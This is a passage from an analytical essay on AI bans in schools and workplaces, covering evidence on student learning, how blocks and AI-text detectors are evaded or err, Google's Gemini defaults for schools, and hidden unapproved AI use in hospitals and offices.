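American data support the same conclusion. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) studied ALEKS, a math platform sold by McGraw Hill, which employs four of the five authors. They compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require working with an on-screen graph. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time high school students spent on word problems fell 31 percent relative to graph problems. It fell 27 percent in college and 9 percent in middle school, with no detectable change in fifth grade.

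On a college placement test, students also sped up on word problems, but only when unsupervised. The odds of answering a word problem correctly, relative to graph problems, fell by about 25 percent in supervised tests and rose by 85 percent in unsupervised ones. Rismanchian and colleagues never observed anyone using AI, and the 25 percent figure is imprecise. But it is hard to think of a change other than AI use that would make students worse at word problems when supervised and better when unsupervised.

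New York's moratorium covers the grades in which American students' habits have changed least, but the Chinese study found larger losses among younger students than older ones. The two findings are compatible if fewer young children use AI on their own but those who do lose more. In that case, a ban in the lower grades could prevent a serious harm that is still uncommon.

#### Why one experiment found a gain

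Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that AI helped students learn. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. They banned AI in half of the sessions. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, students who had been allowed to use it scored 7.2 percentage points higher, and a week later they were still 3.9 points ahead. Some of the first gain came from students who broke the test's rules, but no one broke them a week later. Contractor and Reyes also averaged the results of 14 other experiments and found a modest gain.

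The difference probably lies in what students did with the time that AI saved. In the Chinese county they finished their homework sooner. At Middlebury the time was fixed and most students used all of it, so those with AI spent less time writing and more time reading and searching. Most asked the chatbot to explain things. The few who only had it do the work handed in much better essays than students without AI, but did no better when they wrote unaided a week later. Similarly, in the Chinese county, AI users who spent as long on homework as non-users scored about the same on exams.

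Schools can sometimes influence which of these things happens. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that steered students away from simply collecting answers, and later test scores rose in four of them. In one of these experiments, described in *Guidance Over Adoption*, Gallegos (2026) tested a study assistant in econometrics courses at a Chilean university. According to J-PAL's *Guiding College Students’ AI use Improves Learning*, encouraging students to use the assistant increased use but not academic performance, while guidance on how to use it improved learning.

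### When a ban is sound

The evidence supports keeping students from handing over the work they are supposed to learn from, but not banning every AI product from schools. A sound ban is therefore narrow, such as "no chatbots that give answers during algebra practice". A ban on all AI for students would have removed the harmful chatbot but also the Turkish tutor, which did no measurable harm.

A ban also needs a setting where someone can supervise it. An exam room is the clearest case, and the ALEKS results suggest that supervision works there, but homework is much harder to supervise. *Could ChatGPT get an engineering degree?*, an evaluation of AI on university coursework, recommends returning to in-person exams for courses that mainly test factual knowledge. Where teachers can't supervise an assignment, it advises them to assume that students will use AI. A school that wants students to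 practice algebra unaided might therefore move that practice into class instead of forbidding chatbots at home.

The third condition is a review date set according to how long the evidence takes to appear. In the Chinese county, a review after six months would have shown the fall in monthly exams but missed most of the damage to entrance exams. New York's advisers will report about seven months into the moratorium, which is too early to detect an effect that takes two years. An early review can still correct obvious mistakes, as long as the city schedules a later one to check for slower effects.

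The rule should also state what happens if nobody acts by the review date. Weaver described a similar approach, in which politicians agree in advance that a policy will change automatically under certain conditions, so that nobody has to take the blame for changing it later. But he noted that they can cancel the automatic change, as Swedish and German politicians partly did when they softened automatic pension cuts before elections. If a ban lapses unless it is renewed, officials who want to keep it at least have to give their reasons in public.

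The last condition is a plan to gather evidence during the ban, since otherwise the official is only postponing the decision. That takes a trial in which some classes keep using the tool, with enough students to detect its effect. UMass Amherst's *One Class Used AI, One Didn’t. Their Exam Scores Were the Same* describes a comparison of 29 economics students encouraged to use AI with 28 barred from it. With so few students, equal scores can't rule out a gain like Middlebury's or a loss like Turkey's. The trial should also be long enough to show lasting effects. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial in UK classrooms, measured immediate results and recommended that future studies follow students for several months and use external exams.

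A district can wait for results from elsewhere instead of running all of this research itself, but that works only if other districts don't wait too. Those results are also weaker evidence when they come from a district that has different students or uses a different product.

#### Students with no access elsewhere

Brizard objected to New York's policy on the grounds that poor children would fall behind without AI at school. Whether a ban has that effect depends on what those children lack. The World Bank's author writes that smartphone ownership is nearly universal in most countries, even among teenagers, and that anyone with a smartphone already uses AI through search engines. If so, many poor students can use a chatbot without the school's help. They may still lack the paid version, or an adult who can show them how to learn from it.

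Access alone could even widen the gap. Franco, Irmert and Isaksson (2026), in *Does AI Help or Hurt Learning?*, found that AI did not reduce learning on average, but the benefits went mostly to already advantaged students. Students who pasted more practice questions into the chatbot did worse on the final exam. An AI mentoring program for disadvantaged students, described in *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners*, forbade the AI to supply answers and had it ask students about their strategies instead. The results suggest that such a design can help students manage their own learning.

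The objection is therefore a good argument against banning AI from everything a student does at school. It is much weaker against a ban limited to exams and skills practice, provided the school also teaches students to use AI in supervised lessons. A district that wants a broader ban could still open a supervised room after school for students who have nowhere else to learn to use AI.

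## Why bans on AI tools are hard to enforce

Los Angeles has one of the strictest school bans on AI in the United States and good software to enforce it. Dale (2026) reported for the news site LAist that filters keep an estimated 378,000 students from using generative AI on the district's laptops and tablets. The laptop filter, Lightspeed, can also log how long students spend in each app, to the second. But students can still use a phone to have a chatbot write an essay.

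### Where a network block stops

An institution can filter only the devices and accounts it controls. The Los Angeles block still applies when students sign in to their district profile on a home computer, but according to Dale, the district has no mechanism or policy to stop them from using AI for schoolwork on their own accounts. *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students* (Jiang, 2026) describes a high school in Plymouth, Ohio, that keeps Gemini turned off. Its principal, Michael Martin, said nearly all of his students already had it on their smartphones. Taking phones away would limit access during the school day, but not in the evening, when students do their homework.

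Even when a government blocks a tool for a whole country, people still get around it. At the start of April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and the service was unavailable there for about four weeks. Guides to evading the block appeared online immediately. The usual method was a virtual private network (VPN), which routes internet traffic through a server elsewhere, making a user in Italy appear to be in another country.

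To measure the block's effect, economists could compare Italian programmers with programmers in countries where ChatGPT still worked. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, did this with hourly records of more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Italian output fell by about half in the first two business days and then recovered. Google searches for ways around the block rose, as did the use of Tor, a network that hides where its users are. Kreitmeir and Raschky concluded that people had quickly found ways to evade the block but had lost working time doing so.

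Other estimates of the lost output are quite different. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimated that output fell by 8.7 percent in the first week. It excluded later weeks because programmers had by then found ways around the block, which would have made its effect look smaller. In a larger study of the same event, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), Kreitmeir and Raschky found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones did worse on routine tasks. It is therefore uncertain how much output was lost, and whether beginners' output fell at all.

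The evidence of evasion is more consistent. *Beyond Code* also found that searches for "VPN" rose during the block and fell back when it ended. But a search doesn't prove that someone used ChatGPT, and none of these data show whether individual programmers got around the block. GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant that ran on OpenAI's technology, stayed available throughout, so part of the recovery may have come from programmers switching to a legal substitute. Either way, blocking one product did little to stop programmers from getting help from AI.

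### Catching people who break the rule

An institution can ban AI tools without blocking them, but then someone has to notice when people break the rule. *A Google tool exposes weaknesses in schools' AI policy* (Jones, 2025) describes an English teacher in Los Angeles whose struggling students suddenly began getting A's on tests. He suspected cheating but couldn't work out how they were doing it until a student showed him Google Lens, a visual search tool that Google had recently made easier to use in Chrome. The students only had to click an icon in the toolbar.

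For written work, many schools have turned to AI-text detectors, which are programs that estimate whether a person or an AI wrote a passage. Some of them measure how predictable the words are. A language model gives each possible next word a probability. After "the cat sat on the", for example, "mat" gets a high one and "treaty" a very low one. The detector runs the passage through such a model and combines the probabilities of the words that actually appear into a measure called perplexity:

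*perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ )*

Here *N* is the number of words and *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave to word *i*. If the model gave every word a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10, and if it gave every word one in fifty, the perplexity is 50. AI systems tend to choose likely words, so low perplexity suggests that AI wrote the text. Other detectors are AI models trained on many examples of human and AI writing. Both kinds produce a score, and someone has to decide which scores to flag. Flagging a wider range of scores catches more AI text but also accuses more people who wrote their own work.

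Early detectors often mislabeled human writing as AI-generated. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang and colleagues at Stanford University ran seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61 percent of them, but they rarely flagged essays by American eighth-graders. People writing in a second language tend to use common words in common patterns, which lowers perplexity, a measure of unpredictability that many detectors rely on. After the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the detectors flagged only about 12 percent as AI-generated.

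Those results describe the detectors of early 2023, and at least some products have improved a great deal since. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Jabarian and Imas of the University of Chicago compared three commercial detectors with an open-source one. On longer passages, the best detector, Pangram, almost never mistook human writing for AI writing or AI writing for human writing, even after the researchers had run the AI text through a tool meant to disguise it. The open-source detector did much worse. But the passages came from sources such as news articles, reviews and résumés, not schoolwork, and newer AI models have since replaced the ones tested. A school can't assume that its detector does as well on its students' essays.

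#### How many flags are wrong

Even a fairly accurate detector can produce many false accusations, because most students it checks may be honest. Suppose a school runs 1,000 essays through a detector, 200 written by AI and 800 by students. The first two rows of the table assume the detector catches 80 percent of the AI essays. The last row uses the rates OpenAI published for its detector, which caught 26 percent of AI text and wrongly flagged 9 percent of human text. OpenAI withdrew it in July 2023 because it was too inaccurate.

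| Share of human essays wrongly flagged | AI essays caught | Students wrongly flagged | Share of all flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 160 | 16 | 9 percent |
| 10 percent | 160 | 80 | 33 percent |
| 9 percent (OpenAI, 2023) | 52 | 72 | 58 percent |

In general, if a share *p* of the essays comes from AI, the detector catches a share *s* of those, and it wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, then

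*share of flags that are wrong = f(1 − p) / [ f(1 − p) + s·p ]*

The result depends heavily on *p*, which the school doesn't know. If AI wrote only 50 of the 1,000 essays, the detector with a 2 percent error rate would catch 40 of them and wrongly flag 19 students, so nearly a third of its flags would be wrong. So a school where few students cheat has more reason to doubt each flag than a school where many do, even if both use the same detector.

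A second flag from an AI detector on the same student adds less evidence than it seems to, because the detector may be repeating a mistake. A student whose plain style caused the first false flag will write plainly the next time too. At a 2 percent error rate, the chance of two false flags in a row would be 1 in 2,500 only if the errors fell on students at random. A teacher who treats the second flag as confirmation could end up punishing the student for their style.

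A flag is still a fair reason to look further. The teacher can ask the student to explain the essay, or read earlier drafts in the word processor's history. But that takes time for each student, and the school is again relying on a teacher's judgment. Even a perfect detector would also miss many kinds of AI help. A student who gets an argument from a chatbot and writes it up in their own words has handed in human text, and so has one who copies a chatbot's answer to an equation.

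### What the rule means by "AI"

No one can enforce a rule against AI until someone decides what counts as AI. Spell-checkers and search engines have used machine learning for years, so a rule that forbids "AI" without defining it also forbids them. Few officials intend that, and students who see everyone ignoring part of a rule may reasonably guess they can ignore the rest.

New York and Los Angeles restricted only generative AI, which is better but still covers more than most people expect. Google now often puts an AI-written summary above its search results, so an ordinary search can break the ban if a school applies it literally. A single writing program may fix a misspelled word, suggest a smoother sentence and offer to draft the whole page, and it isn't obvious when the student has begun to use generative AI.

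A list of forbidden products is clearer, but it goes out of date and misses products that run on a forbidden company's model, such as New York's Playlab lessons, which run on Claude. Lightspeed blocks whatever it categorizes as an AI tool, so in practice its categories define "AI" for Los Angeles students. A search engine with a built-in chatbot doesn't fit neatly into any of them.

A better rule would describe what students must do themselves. "Write your own sentences and solve the problems yourself" allows a spell-checker, covers future chatbots, and makes sense to a twelve-year-old. But no filter can enforce it, because the same website can explain a problem or solve it. Schools therefore have to choose between rules that software can enforce, which let a lot through, and rules that match what teachers care about, which need a teacher to enforce them. Some judges had the same problem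 when they wrote orders about AI in court filings.

### Google puts AI into the classroom

Embedded AI makes enforcement even harder because suppliers can add it to products that schools already use. The head of Securly, which sells online safety services to schools, described administrators' efforts to work out where students can use Google's Gemini as "whack-a-mole." Google is the most important supplier in American schools. According to a parents' lawsuit quoted in ABC News' *Google faces lawsuit from parents over AI in schools* (2026), its Chromebook laptops are in about 80 percent of US classrooms.

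#### The August switch

In August 2026, Google gave students of all ages access to the Gemini tab in Google Classroom, the platform where teachers post assignments. The tab was previously available only to students aged 18 or over. Students can use it to make flashcards and practice quizzes or ask for help with math and writing assignments. Jiang reports that the change reached only districts that had already given students the Gemini app or Gemini Notebook. Gemini stayed off in districts that had switched it off for students.

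Google argued that the tab lets students work with their own course materials and draws on effective teaching practices. It had announced the plan in June, and administrators could turn Gemini off at any time, but Martin, the Ohio principal, learned of the change from a news story. Justin Reich, who studies education technology at MIT, objected that districts had to decide almost immediately, without their usual time to evaluate a new tool. Robbie Torney, who assesses AI products at an institute run by the nonprofit Common Sense Media, said the rollout "defaults to adoption rather than permission".

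Torney's complaint matters for any ban that relies on settings. A district that allowed the Gemini app for a few supervised classes may not have meant to put a chatbot alongside every child's homework, but that could happen if nobody checked the settings in August. Google could have left the chatbot off by default, as Microsoft does with Copilot for school students. An administrator has to turn Copilot on for those aged 13 or over.

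#### The November condition

On November 3, Google changed the default so that Gemini, Gemini Notebook, Gemini in Classroom and Google Search would be off for students until administrators turned them on, according to *Google will cut off search access for students* (Ortutay, 2026). The company said it wanted schools to have control over AI in their classrooms. But schools that rejected AI would also lose Search, and *Google is making it harder for schools to say no to AI* (McNeal, 2026) reported that their students would see a notice that Search was unavailable. The change takes effect early in 2027, according to *Google ties student Search access to AI tools* (Semblen, 2026), a timeline of press coverage.

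*Google clarifies school AI policy, but dispute over student searches remains* (2026) explains that schools can refuse the Gemini chatbot and keep Search, but that Search comes with two AI features. AI Overview writes the summaries above the results, and AI Mode lets users converse with it as they would with a chatbot. Google offers no version of Search without them. Many early reports suggested that schools had to accept Gemini to keep Search, but Google then clarified that administrators could turn on each product separately. It told the technology site Ars Technica that the clarification hadn't changed its policy.

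Google's AI Mode alone could defeat a ban on using chatbots for homework. Common Sense Media tested Google's AI search tools in May and June 2026, and AI Mode answered every homework question the testers asked, according to *Scathing Analysis Concludes Google Search's AI Tools Are Bad for Kids* (Klein, 2026). Google replied that it couldn't replicate many of the report's results and that the queries were "contrived" and ambiguous. That objection is reasonable for some of the mental-health tests, where testers typed a line or two that could mean several things, but it is weaker for the homework tests, since a student might ask a search engine for the answer to an assignment. The testers posed as children using personal accounts, so the results may not apply fully to accounts that schools manage.

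Google's main reason for the condition, quoted in TechRadar's headline, is that "Search and AI are deeply integrated". Lina Khan, former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said Google was using a search monopoly "to coerce schools into adopting AI". Josh Golin, head of the children's advocacy group Fairplay, told Ortutay that schools should take Google at its word and turn off Search as well. Few administrators will find that easy. In The Next Web, Amanda Bickerstaff of AI for Education asked, "What are you going to say? That kids can’t search the web?"

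Google's reason is probably true of parts of Search that nobody is asking it to remove, such as the systems that rank results. It is much less convincing for the two features in dispute, because some schools have already removed them. Jack Kelanic, the chief information officer of Los Angeles's school district, told a school board committee in November that the district had disabled AI Mode on students' devices at the start of the school year. The president of the American Association of School Librarians told K-12 Dive that many districts had stopped students from conversing with Google's AI summaries. Torney therefore overstated the problem when he wrote, in *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools*, that no administrator could turn off the AI in Search. Google provides no switch, but schools can sometimes turn it off with other companies' software.

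#### What happened next

For more than ten weeks while the Los Angeles school district's ban on generative AI was in place, students who searched Google on a school laptop could still get AI-written answers from AI Overview. *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI features* (Ortutay, Gecker and Mumphrey, 2026) reported that the board's AI committee met on Friday, November 13, and that the summaries were gone by Monday. The district, the second largest in the country, made no announcement and said only that it had "temporarily suspended" the feature. Merod (2026), in *How are schools responding to Google's AI Search controversy?*, wrote that the district had reportedly used a third-party app to do this.

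That solution may not last, because a filter that hides part of another company's web page can fail whenever that company redesigns the page. Google has given no sign that it will help. On December 1, parents from eight states sued Google for an order to "eliminate" Gemini from its education products. They did not seek damages. On the same day, according to Semblen, 39 House Democrats asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to investigate. As of early December, Google had not withdrawn the condition.

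### What institutions can enforce

A school can enforce a ban without a detector or a definition of AI if students take the exam on paper, under supervision, with their phones outside the room. Supervision works less well when students use laptops, as the teacher in Los Angeles discovered, because a student can get help on the same screen that shows the test. A school that tests on computers has to lock the browser as well as watch the room, and it should try the locked browser on a student's account before the exam.

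Schools can also enforce rules about what they buy. New York is making suppliers turn off the AI in more than 30 classroom products or lose their place in its schools. If a supplier removes the feature from students' accounts, they can't use it in that product on any device, including a home computer that a network block wouldn't reach. A good contract would also keep any new AI feature off until the district approves it. With that clause, districts wouldn't have had to rush to decide about Gemini in August.

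A district can insist on such terms only if it can use another vendor. Replacing a reading app is easy, but replacing Google is hard because many schools use its laptops, documents and assignments all day. Search may be easier to replace than Google's other products. New York's chancellor said in November that the city would "explore other search options" if Google did not reconsider, and Kelanic told the Los Angeles committee that his district was not bound to Google's products. If both districts moved, Google would have a stronger reason to build the switch it says it can't offer.

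Someone also has to check that a feature is off. When AI Overview disappeared in Los Angeles, Schools Beyond Screens LA, a parents' group that had campaigned for limits on classroom technology, asked families to send videos of what appeared on their children's laptops. The videos confirmed the change before the district did, according to Ortutay and colleagues. A district could run the same test after every software update with one laptop and one student account.

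## How forbidden use becomes hidden and escapes review

A school district can use a test laptop to confirm that an AI feature is off, but not to find out what teachers and students do on their own phones. If people keep using a banned tool, the institution loses track of who uses it and for what, and may miss the resulting mistakes.

In a hypothetical hospital that bans chatbots, doctors still have just as much paperwork, so one of them pastes her notes into a chatbot on her phone and copies the summary into the patient's record. She tells no one because that would mean admitting she broke a rule. The colleague who reviews the summary looks for mistakes that tired doctors make, such as a wrong date, and misses a fluent sentence about a symptom the patient never had. If somebody finds the false sentence later, they blame the doctor's memory, and the incident report doesn't mention AI. At the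 end of the year, the hospital's leaders have no reports of AI errors and conclude that the ban works, but they can't tell from the lack of reports whether doctors obeyed the ban or hid their chatbot use.

### Why people go on using a forbidden tool

*Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care* (Petersson, Irgang and colleagues, 2026) uncovered unapproved use by accident, in a survey of 357 physicians who used AI at work. The survey ran from December 2023 to January 2024 and asked open questions, such as how AI had changed their work. In response, doctors volunteered that they were using tools their hospitals had never bought or approved, mainly ChatGPT, through personal accounts on private devices. They used it for second opinions on rare cases, lists of possible diagnoses, and help with documentation and messages to patients. They said it reduced their workload and gave them knowledge that was hard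 to get through the usual channels.

The clinical uses were unauthorized even without a hospital ban, because European Union law requires software meant for diagnosis or treatment to pass an assessment as a medical device, and ChatGPT had not. The survey included only doctors who already used AI, so it can't show how common the practice was.

Rader and Brownstein (2026), two researchers at Boston Children's Hospital, argue in *Shadow AI and the Limits of Institutional Agility* that doctors are adopting AI tools faster than health systems can evaluate them, which leaves early adopters to test them alone. That wastes what they learn, because a doctor who notices that a chatbot confuses two drugs can stop asking it about them but can't easily warn her colleagues without revealing her own forbidden use.

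Some people lose more than others by obeying a ban. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) reports interviews with blind and low-vision software professionals, some of whom worked at companies that prohibited generative AI. One described having to choose between using it secretly and being slower at the job. Three used it on their own laptops instead of company machines. Participants also avoided leaving behind AI-generated material that could get them into trouble, which removes the traces a reviewer would need. Even a participant who was allowed some AI use described it to the employer only vaguely, for fear that details would lead to new restrictions.

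### Counting people who are hiding something

Wolters Kluwer (2026), which sells information and software to hospitals, surveyed 518 American health workers in December 2025. About half were care providers and half were administrators. Forty percent had come across an unapproved AI tool at work, and about one in ten had used one for direct patient care. *How are shadow AI tools used in healthcare?* reports that 17 percent had used an unapproved tool for any purpose, and 41 percent knew of colleagues who did.

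Speed was the most common reason for using unapproved tools, given by 51 percent of administrators and 45 percent of providers. Another 39 percent of administrators and about a quarter of providers said that the unapproved tool worked better or that they had no approved one. The survey combined these two reasons, although they are different problems and a hospital can fix the second by approving a tool. About a quarter of providers cited curiosity. If only people who had used unapproved tools answered this question, the percentages describe fewer than 90 people.

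Wolters Kluwer, which sponsored the survey, sells a competing AI tool that helps clinicians make decisions, as Healthcare Dive pointed out. It advertises the tool on the same sheet as the survey results. The company gains when hospitals worry about unapproved AI. Its figures may still be right, but surveys by people with nothing to sell are better evidence.

*General practitioners' adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice* reports one such survey, of 1,005 UK general practitioners in January 2025. The doctors came from an online panel, so they may have been keener on technology than most. Of these doctors, 25 percent said they used generative AI in their clinical work, and about a quarter of those used it to suggest possible diagnoses. Only 3 percent said their employer had prohibited it, so bans can't explain much of this use. But 85 percent said their employer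 had not encouraged it, and 95 percent had received no professional training in it.

A much larger Danish survey found the same thing in other jobs. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations, including teachers, journalists and lawyers, in late 2024. About 6 percent said their employer prohibited chatbots. Among workers whose employers offered no encouragement, no chatbot and no training, 41 percent had used a chatbot at work. Some of these workers were under a ban, some had permission and some had no rule to follow, so the figure doesn't show how many people broke a ban. It shows that many people start using AI without their employer's help, and an employer who isn't involved may not know about it.

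None of these surveys covered soldiers, so they can't show whether Chaillan was right that the Space Force memo would push people onto personal devices.

All of these figures depend on people admitting what they do. The Hechinger Report described an anonymous survey of 338 University of Chicago undergraduates, in which 60 percent said they used AI but 90 percent thought the average student did. The researchers suspect that students underreport their own use out of shame, but say they may also overestimate everyone else's because they keep seeing ChatGPT on other people's screens. The Wolters Kluwer survey has a similar gap, with 17 percent admitting use and 41 percent knowing of colleagues' use. That gap is just as ambiguous, because many respondents could have had the same colleague in mind.

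*Generative AI in Higher Education* (Contractor and Reyes, 2025) found almost no gap between perceived and self-reported AI use at Middlebury College in Vermont. Students thought 64.5 percent of their peers regularly used AI for schoolwork, and 62 percent said they themselves used AI at least a few times a month. Surveys probably miss some hidden users, but the true number isn't necessarily far higher than the reported one.

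### Why people keep quiet even when AI is allowed

People who break a rule have an obvious reason to hide it, but those who use AI with permission may also stay silent because others think less of them for using it. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, in which people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI. According to *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), trust fell by 16 percent among students who learned that their professor had graded with AI, and by 20 percent among clients who learned that their graphic designer had used it.

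Schilke and Reimann looked for a way to disclose AI use without losing trust. Participants still lost trust in a person who said that AI had only proofread the work, or that a human had checked it. Making disclosure mandatory didn't help, and even participants who often used AI themselves lost trust in people who disclosed using it. Trust fell most when somebody else exposed the use.

Whether that last result favors honesty depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose that disclosing AI use lowers trust in a person by 20 points and being exposed lowers it by 40. Someone who cares only about trust does better by staying silent as long as the chance of exposure is below one in two. For most office documents, it is probably far lower. A ban makes disclosure even less attractive, because the person who discloses may face punishment as well as disapproval.

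In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann examined the reasons for the penalty for disclosing AI use. Participants saw people who disclosed it as departing from normal practice, less committed to their work and less authentic. The researchers warned that disclosure rules can therefore encourage concealment and penalize people who comply, even when their work is just as good. This is a reasonable inference, but the experiments measured what observers thought of AI users, not whether those users went on to hide their AI use.

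The penalty for using AI can lead people to hide their use only if they expect it. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 participants, in which people correctly expected others to judge them as less competent and less motivated if they used AI at work. *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024) includes a summary of the research, which says that observers judged AI users more harshly than people who had help from another source, so the objection was to AI in particular. In a hiring task, participants who didn't use AI themselves hired AI users at a lower rate. An employee may therefore have good reason to disclose AI use only to a boss who also uses it.

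*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) examined how much detail news articles gave about their use of AI and found that not every disclosure lowered readers' trust. Schilke and Reimann think the loss of trust from disclosure may fade as AI becomes more familiar.

#### When the rule only asks people to say so

Most academic journals allow authors to use AI, so their disclosure rules are a test of how people respond to such rules. The American Association for Cancer Research requires authors to declare AI use. A detector found text that was probably AI-generated in 23 percent of the abstracts submitted to the association's journals in 2024, but fewer than a quarter of authors disclosed their use (Price 2025, *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews*, citing Nature).

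Disclosure is even rarer across science as a whole. In *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, He and Bu (2025) examined 5,114 leading journals, about 70 percent of which had an AI policy. Nearly all of those policies required disclosure, and only 27 journals banned AI outright. AI-generated text increased just as fast in journals with a policy as in those without. He and Bu also searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that 76 disclosed using AI for writing. They estimated that by early 2025, only one paper disclosed AI use for every 40 that showed statistical signs of it.

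Some of those 40 authors may not have broken any rule. He and Bu couldn't distinguish papers written by AI from papers whose grammar it had corrected, and authors may not know how much help they have to declare. Many of the policies were also recent. Disclosure rose from 0.01 percent of papers in early 2023 to 0.43 percent two years later. Still, an editor who relied on disclosures to decide which papers needed extra checks would have missed nearly all the papers that used AI, even though authors were allowed to use it.

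### A worked example of uncaught errors

A ban reduces the amount of AI-written work but may also make the errors in what remains harder to catch, so an institution can end up with fewer bad documents or more, depending on which effect is larger.

Suppose an office produces 1,000 documents a month. When it permits AI, staff use it for 60 percent of its documents and say so. Five percent of the AI-assisted documents contain an error, and reviewers, who know which documents to check and what to look for, catch 80 percent of those errors. Under a ban, staff use AI less but hide it, and reviewers catch only 30 percent of the errors in AI-assisted documents.

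| Policy | Documents using AI | With an error | Caught | Uncaught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI permitted, 60 percent use it | 600 | 30 | 24 | 6 |
| Ban, 25 percent use it secretly | 250 | 12.5 | 3.75 | 8.75 |
| Ban, 10 percent use it secretly | 100 | 5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

If the ban cuts AI use to 25 percent of documents, more errors get through than before, although staff use AI less than half as often. If it cuts use to 10 percent, fewer get through. To find the point where the two policies are equal, let *u* be the share of documents that use AI when it is permitted, *h* the share that use it secretly under the ban, and *c* and *k* the shares of errors that reviewers catch under permission and under the ban. The ban leaves fewer uncaught errors if

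*h < u × (1 − c) / (1 − k)*

With these numbers, the right-hand side is 0.6 × 0.2 / 0.7, or about 17 percent. The ban therefore has to eliminate more than 70 percent of AI use before it makes the office safer. The tool's error rate doesn't appear in the formula because it affects both policies equally. A more or less accurate chatbot would change how many errors get through but not which policy lets fewer through, unless people used it for different tasks once they had to hide it.

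The result depends heavily on the difference between the 80 and 30 percent catch rates. If the office permits AI but reviews the work no better than it would under a ban, 21 errors get through, and any ban that reduces AI use is an improvement. An institution that can't trace which text came from AI, as Veterans Affairs can't in its patients' records, may be in that position. Reviewers who know that a document was written with AI could also come to trust the tool too much and check less carefully.

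The example also leaves out the errors people make without AI. Suppose one in every 200 documents written without AI contains an error that nobody catches. Staff write more of these documents under a ban, so hidden use now has to fall below 10 percent for the ban to be safer. If the rate is one in 100, people working without AI let through as many errors per document as people with permitted AI, and the ban can't be safer at any level of hidden use.

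The example also leaves out how serious each error is and the risk of data leaking when someone uses a personal account instead of a tool the institution has vetted. It fits schools poorly, because a chatbot's correct answers can still keep students from learning.

### Whether bans cause hidden use

A ban creates some hidden use by definition. If a school forbids a chatbot that a teacher has been using openly, she becomes a hidden user just by continuing. The worked example depends on how many people stop using the tool after a ban.

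Comparing workplaces with and without bans won't show whether bans reduce AI use or only hide it. Humlum and Vestergaard found that bans remain mostly in jobs that involve sensitive data or demand high factual accuracy, such as financial advice and law, and people in those jobs might use AI differently even without a ban. But in their earlier survey of 18,000 Danish workers, *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* (2024), they found that employers' restrictions often kept people from using ChatGPT, so some people do obey.

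#### What students say they would do

An experiment at a Norwegian business school came closer to isolating the effect of a ban. In *Will Artificial Intelligence Get in the Way of Achieving Gender Equality?*, Carvajal, Franco and Isaksson (2024) surveyed 595 students and randomly assigned each to imagine a course that either allowed AI or banned it. Among men, 87.3 percent intended to use AI when it was allowed and 66.7 percent when it was banned. Among women, the share fell further, from 82.8 to 45.6 percent. Women with the highest admission grades said they would give AI up if it was banned, while men said they would use it regardless of their grades.

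Among men and women combined, the ban reduced intended use by about a third. If it had the same effect in the invented office, staff would still use AI for 40 percent of documents, and 14 errors would get through instead of 6. The difference between men and women suggests that a ban works mainly on people inclined to follow rules. If those people are also more careful with AI, those who keep using it need more checking than the average user did before the ban.

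The Middlebury survey suggests the opposite. In it, 52.5 percent of students said they would be likely to use AI if they could do so freely, but only 13.3 percent said so under a ban. If a ban cut use by the same three-quarters in the office, about 5 errors would go uncaught, slightly fewer than if the office permitted AI. But Contractor and Reyes asked each student about all the policies in a single question, which may have encouraged contrasting answers. Carvajal and colleagues avoided this problem by showing each student only one policy. In both studies students predicted their own behavior, and a ban is harder to obey the night before an essay is due than it seems in a survey.

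#### What people did

The cancer research association also banned reviewers from using AI to write their reports on other people's papers. Detections of AI text in those reports fell by half in late 2023, after the ban, but had more than doubled by early 2024, according to Nature's *AI tool detects LLM-generated text in research papers and peer reviews*. A publisher who checked only at the end of 2023 would have thought the ban had worked. But without similar journals that had no ban to compare against, nobody can say how much higher the later figure would have been without it.

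Strict enforcement can change behavior for longer. Within months of ChatGPT's release, 18 communities on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites, banned AI-generated answers. Moderators deleted the ones they found and sometimes suspended the people who posted them. *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026) compared these communities with similar ones that had no ban. In the communities with bans, the number of questions rose by 13 percent, and people wrote longer answers that took more effort. But the share of questions that received a satisfactory answer within the usual time fell by 3.3 percent. These changes appeared only in communities outside science and technology.

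The slower answers suggest that some people really had stopped using AI, although Ma and colleagues couldn't count the AI answers that moderators missed. Forbidden use is also easier to detect on Stack Exchange than in a hospital or an office, because every answer is public and any reader can report a suspicious one.

The clearest evidence of hidden use under a ban comes from ICML, a large machine learning conference, whose organizers set a trap for their reviewers in 2026. One of the conference's two policies forbade reviewers from using AI, and the other let them use it to understand papers and polish their reviews. The organizers applied the ban only to reviewers who had chosen it or had said that either policy was fine.

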